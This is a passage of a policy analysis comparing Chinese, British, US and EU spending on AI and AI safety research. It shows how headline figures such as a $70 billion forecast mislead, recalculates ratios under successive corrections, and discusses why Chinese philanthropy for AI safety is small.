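Acharya and Arnold point out that Jamieson mentioned neither research nor public money. Her method isn't public. She had just described China's goal of a domestic AI industry worth $150 billion by 2030, and she gave her figures to put that number into perspective. So she was probably talking about the size of a market, which would include whatever companies buy.

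Jamieson did invite a comparison, though, saying "Go compare what we're spending to what China is spending" (Pawlyk, 2018, *China Leaving US Behind on Artificial Intelligence*). Pawlyk puts the Pentagon's AI spending at "hundreds of millions" of dollars, which would make the Chinese figure roughly 80 to 350 times as large. But Pawlyk also cites an estimate by the research firm Govini that works out at about $2.4 billion for fiscal year 2017. Jamieson's figure for China that year, $12 billion, is five times that estimate.

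The Next Web (2018) contrasted the $70 billion with American spending of "a couple billion". A year later, Wood and Bowman's *America is in an AI fight for its life*, in The Hill, compared it with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to invest in AI research and development in 2020. The article referred only to "China's spending on AI", but a reader would naturally assume that both numbers were for government research. MIT Technology Review then described the $70 billion as projected Chinese government spending, in an article whose main point was that the real figure was much lower.

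The forecast was probably far too high even for the whole market. To reach it, spending would have had to grow by 80 percent a year for three years. The market research firm IDC put worldwide AI spending at $50.1 billion in 2020, according to Help Net Security's *Worldwide AI spending to reach more than $110 billion in 2024*. A report that IDC co-wrote put China's AI market at $6.27 billion that year, according to Xinhua's *China to become major impetus to global AI market growth* (2020). IDC may have used a narrower definition than Jamieson, but it would have to be 11 times narrower to explain the difference.

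A fairer version of the comparison in The Hill would use government research on both sides. Acharya and Arnold's range for China in 2018, including defence, is $2.0 to 8.4 billion. The US government planned to spend about $5 billion in 2020, $4 billion of it at the Pentagon and nearly $1 billion at civilian agencies. On these figures, China's spending is 0.4 to 1.7 times America's, instead of 17.5 times. The comparison is still loose, because the years differ, the Chinese range includes local government spending, and its defence part is little more than a guess.

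### The figures side by side

Comparisons of AI safety spending can go wrong in the same ways. The table compares the Chinese range, scaled to the 2025 science budget, with some of the foreign figures. It converts currencies at the 3 December rates in Xinhua's *Market exchange rates in China* (2026), which were 6.7052 yuan to the dollar, 7.2447 to the euro and 8.6993 to the pound.

| Foreign money, per year | Million dollars | Chinese range of $25–250 million divided by this |
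|---|---|---|
| Britain: AISI and Safeguarded AI, £78–86 million | 101–112 | 0.2–2.5 |
| United States: CAISI, at most $10 million | 10 | 2.5–25 |
| United States: all of NIST's AI work, at least $55 million | 55 | 0.5–4.5 |
| EU: AI Office technical assistance, €3 million | 3.2 | 8–77 |

The last row compares a guess at spending by all levels of the Chinese government with a single €3 million contract budget at one European Union office, so it doesn't show that China spends up to 77 times as much on AI safety as the European Union. The CAISI row has the same problem, because it leaves out the National Science Foundation, the Pentagon and the rest of NIST.

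### Correcting one thing at a time

Only the British figures are complete enough to correct step by step. Suppose an analyst adds AISI's £240 million from the Spending Review, the £120 million announced in October 2026 and the £59 million for Safeguarded AI to get £419 million. This avoids double counting, but the total covers several years, while the Chinese range covers one. Each row of the table includes the corrections from the rows above it, and the British figures from the second row on are midpoints.

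| Correction | China, million dollars | Britain, million dollars | China divided by Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25–250 | 544 | 0.05–0.5 |
| Multi-year totals made yearly | 25–250 | 152 | 0.2–1.7 |
| New announcement left out | 25–250 | 106 | 0.2–2.4 |
| Middle definition of safety on both sides | 25–84 | 106 | 0.2–0.8 |
| Purchasing power parity | 49–160 | 117 | 0.4–1.4 |
| Central government money only | 16–54 | 117 | 0.1–0.5 |
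| Computing and salaries paid by others | 25–81 | 121 | 0.2–0.7 |

The first two corrections raise the top of the range about fivefold, although the Chinese figures stay the same. An article on CSET's website contains an example of the same mistake in the other direction. Gregory Allen, then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compared a Shanghai programme of "$15 billion over 10 years" with "$2 billion over five years" at DARPA, and warned that a Chinese provincial government might outspend the US federal government. Per year, the ratio falls from 7.5 to 3.75. If Allen meant the AI fund that Shanghai launched with a tenth of its target, the money available was about $150 million a year, less than half of DARPA's $400 million. DARPA is also only one federal agency, and the Shanghai fund buys shares.

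The British figure is still a budget even without the October announcement, whereas the Chinese range mixes actual and planned spending.

For the middle definition of safety, the table counts 1 percent of Chinese AI research as safety, the share found in the megaproject's 2018 to 2022 calls. The original range of 1 to 3 percent also allowed for data security and legal research, which the table leaves out. Part of Safeguarded AI is ordinary computer security and should be left out too, but removing the whole programme would only lower the British figure to £66 million and raise the ratio to 0.3–1.0. Under the narrow definition, the same calls give a Chinese share of zero, so this method can't produce a useful ratio.

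#### Exchange rates and purchasing power

Market exchange rates don't reflect how many hours of a researcher's time a yuan buys in Beijing. Purchasing power parity (PPP) is a conversion rate that equalises what money buys in two countries, and using it can change international comparisons a lot. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* projects world output for 2026 at about $126 trillion at market rates and $223 trillion at PPP.

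The table assumes that 3.5 yuan in China or 0.7 pounds in Britain buys as much as a dollar in the United States. These are round numbers for illustration, not official rates. At these rates, China's spending rises by 92 percent and Britain's by 10 percent, so the ratio of Chinese to British spending goes up by a factor of 1.74. Using the December 2026 market rate instead of the 6.9 yuan to the dollar in Acharya and Arnold's paper changes the Chinese figure by only 3 percent.

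PPP rates for a whole economy reflect the price of rent, haircuts and vegetables. They suit a student's stipend much better than a server, whose main parts a Chinese laboratory may have to buy on the world market. Suppose a project spends 7 million yuan on people and 3 million on servers:

| Conversion | Million dollars |
|---|---|
| Everything at the market rate | 1.5 |
| People at 3.5 yuan, servers at the market rate | 2.4 |
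| Everything at 3.5 yuan | 2.9 |

The middle row is probably the most sensible, but it requires a breakdown of costs that Chinese grant records don't provide. Even with that breakdown, a general price index may greatly understate the cost of a leading AI researcher in Beijing whom foreign companies are trying to hire.

#### Local money and borrowed staff

If AI safety spending is split between central and local governments in the same way as science spending in general, leaving out local spending cuts the Chinese figure by two thirds. The British figure stays the same because it contains only central spending. A comparison of what the two countries' taxpayers provide should include local spending, but a comparison with US federal spending, such as the one by Colvin and colleagues, should not.

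Comparisons can mislead when they count different levels of government on each side. The EU's testing facilities, for example, receive €44 million a year, about half from the EU and half from its member states. Comparing all Chinese public money with the EU's €22 million gives a ratio six times as high as comparing only China's central money with the full €44 million. When both sides are counted the same way, the ratio for all levels of government and the ratio for the top level alone differ by a factor of 1.5.

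The last row adds costs that someone else pays. AISI pays its own staff but uses shared public computers, for which the table adds an assumed £3 million. China's science budget may leave out the salaries of professors paid from education budgets. NSFC grants exclude senior researchers' salaries and, according to Colvin and colleagues, may not fully cover junior ones. The table adds an invented 50 percent for these missing salaries.

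The last row includes the most corrections, but it isn't necessarily the most accurate. If the safety share were 3 percent instead of 1 percent, the top of that row's range would be 2.0 instead of 0.7. If the Chinese figure were 1 percent of the $138 million that Colvin and colleagues identified, with no extrapolation, the ratio at market rates would be about 0.01.

### When a figure is missing

Counting only money with a published amount and a clear safety purpose gives a total of 500,000 yuan for China under the narrow definition, for the NSFC's alignment project. AISI's budget is 574 million yuan at the market rate, more than 1,100 times as much. This ratio mostly reflects how much the two governments publish. It excludes spending on safety research at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and on any safety research funded by the NSFC's ordinary grants.

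Others have treated missing figures as a sign of large sums. According to CNAS (2019), total Chinese government spending on AI to implement the national plans was not public but "clearly in the tens of billions of dollars". It cited commitments of 100 billion yuan each by at least two regional governments. Together these come to about $29 billion, so the claim may fairly describe announcements over many years. But spread over ten years, they would be about $3 billion a year, much of it from outside investors.

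The article on CSET's website attributes the gaps in the Chinese figures to "certainly deliberate obfuscation", a much stronger claim than the finding by Colvin and colleagues that the data are incomplete and hard to compare. The article is right that the researchers' low total doesn't show that China spends less than it announces, and doesn't rule out that it spends more.

The lack of a published figure for Chinese spending on AI safety research doesn't show that the spending is large. Secrecy would be evidence of large sums if governments hid large programmes more often than small ones, as they may do with weapons research. But CnAISDA has no published budget because it started without one, and a university with a small safety group has no reason to report its spending separately. American budget documents don't list safety research separately either, and few people would conclude from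 this that the US government secretly spends billions on it.

### Public money is only part of the total

In May 2024, US Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer said that China would get ahead if it invested $50 billion in AI and America invested "in nothing". Ritchie Frierson (2024), in *Bolstering U.S. AI Superiority*, objects that this overlooks the American private sector. Between 2013 and 2022, AI start-ups raised $213 billion in venture capital in the United States and $82 billion in China. Neither sum is research spending, and some of the Chinese money may have come from the state. Still, excluding private money from the comparison omits more American funding than Chinese funding.

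Besides companies, the main private source of money for AI safety is philanthropy. ChinaTalk estimates that it provides $250 million to $600 million a year in the West, while the safety-specific public budgets in the first table (AISI, Safeguarded AI, CAISI and the AI Office's contracts) total about $120 million. The Chinese range is 0.2 to 2.1 times this public total, but only 0.03 to 0.7 times the total with philanthropy included, if Chinese philanthropy for AI safety is close to zero. The philanthropic figure is one author's estimate, and some of the money presumably pays for policy work and training instead of research. The same author expects philanthropic funding to pass $1 billion next year, after Anthropic and OpenAI go public, so the comparison could soon change considerably even if government budgets stay the same.

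#### Why Chinese donors give so little

ChinaTalk's explanation is mainly legal. The 2016 Charity Law requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision, and it puts charity work under Communist Party leadership. The state wanted private money for schools, hospitals and poverty relief, but not independent organisations with their own agendas. A small non-profit that studies loss of control over AI fits badly into this system.

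The law on foreign non-profits, passed the same year as the Charity Law, cut off most foreign funding by putting foreign donors under the supervision of public-security authorities. According to ChinaTalk, it may matter more for AI safety than the Charity Law. Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British charity ODI, found that many Chinese non-profits went from getting 80 to 90 percent of their funding from abroad to getting the same share from within China.

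Americans gave $557 billion to charity in 2023, about 27 times the Chinese total, although the combined wealth of American billionaires is only about four times that of Chinese billionaires. Companies provided 77 percent of Chinese donations, while individuals provided 67 percent of American ones. The source matters because an unusual cause often depends on one rich person's convictions, and a company may prefer a cause its government already approves of.

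But the same article contains evidence for other explanations. Distrust of charities is older than the 2016 laws. A 2011 scandal badly damaged confidence in major charities, and China has long ranked near the bottom of an international index of giving. The Charity Law also clarified tax incentives and gave charities a firmer legal status, which should have made some donations easier. Chinese donors gave roughly $2 billion to scientific research in 2023, so the law allows such donations. If 1 percent of that went to AI safety, the total would be about $20 million a year, comparable to the low end of the range for public spending.

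ChinaTalk also points out that one or two committed billionaires could fund a sizable field. China has 539 billionaires, so the lack of such donors may have as much to do with interest as with law. The legal explanation is more convincing for independent organisations than for university research, where the number of Chinese safety papers has grown quickly without much charitable money. The laws probably push safety work into universities and state institutes, but it is less clear that they reduce the total by much.

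### Which comparisons hold up

A comparison between two named programmes can still hold after all the corrections if the difference is large enough. The NSFC planned 500,000 yuan for one alignment project over one year. Britain's Alignment Project has £27 million, or about 78 million yuan a year if it lasts three years, which is 157 times as much. Using the assumed PPP rates lowers the ratio to about 90, and if only half of the fund is British public money, it falls to 45. The British programme is still far larger, but this doesn't show that Britain spends 45 times as much as China on alignment research.

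The verification task in China's 2020 megaproject call is reasonably comparable to Safeguarded AI as ARIA first designed it. If the call's budget were split equally among its tasks, the verification task would get 25.5 million yuan. Safeguarded AI has £59 million, about 20 times as much at the market exchange rate and 12 times at the assumed PPP rates. The equal-split estimate could be off by a factor of two or three and Safeguarded AI would still have more money. But the programmes started several years apart, so this comparison is weak evidence about the two countries today.

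Even after corrections, countries can't be reliably ranked by total spending. In the correction table, the ratio between China and Britain is below 1 in some rows and ranges from below 1 to above 1 in others, depending on choices that reasonable analysts could make differently. Nobody has added up spending by the United States or the EU, so those comparisons lack a total on both sides. AISI can't be compared with the Shanghai AI Laboratory or CnAISDA because no budget figure is available for either Chinese body, and no correction makes a guidance fund comparable with a research budget.

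### Whether to publish a rough comparison anyway

The best argument for publishing a rough estimate is that bad numbers spread when there is no better one. The $70 billion figure had circulated for more than a year before Acharya and Arnold published their estimate. Their range was wide and their confidence was mostly low, but the estimate was enough for newspapers to challenge the claim. The South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* compared Jamieson's forecast with the new estimate and with nearly $1 billion of American civilian spending. A rough figure for safety spending could help challenge claims that China spends billions on it, or nothing at all. It would also show which missing document would improve the estimate most.

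The argument against publishing a ratio for AI safety spending is that readers drop the caveats. Acharya and Arnold gave their estimate for defence research "very low certainty", yet MIT Technology Review, in an article debunking another number, used their work to suggest that the United States might be outspending China on military AI. The magazine later corrected the article to be more cautious about Chinese military spending. If a specialist magazine could overstate the estimate, a politician with one line in a speech is unlikely to do better. People who want to cut safety budgets could also cite a claim like "China spends a fifth of what we do", even if the fifth came from an assumed 1 percent.

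Publishing a comparison seems better than leaving figures like Jamieson's as the only ones available, provided that the analyst gives a range, shows every assumed input and doesn't calculate a single headline ratio. Someone will probably quote only the top of the range anyway, but others will be able to check where it came from.
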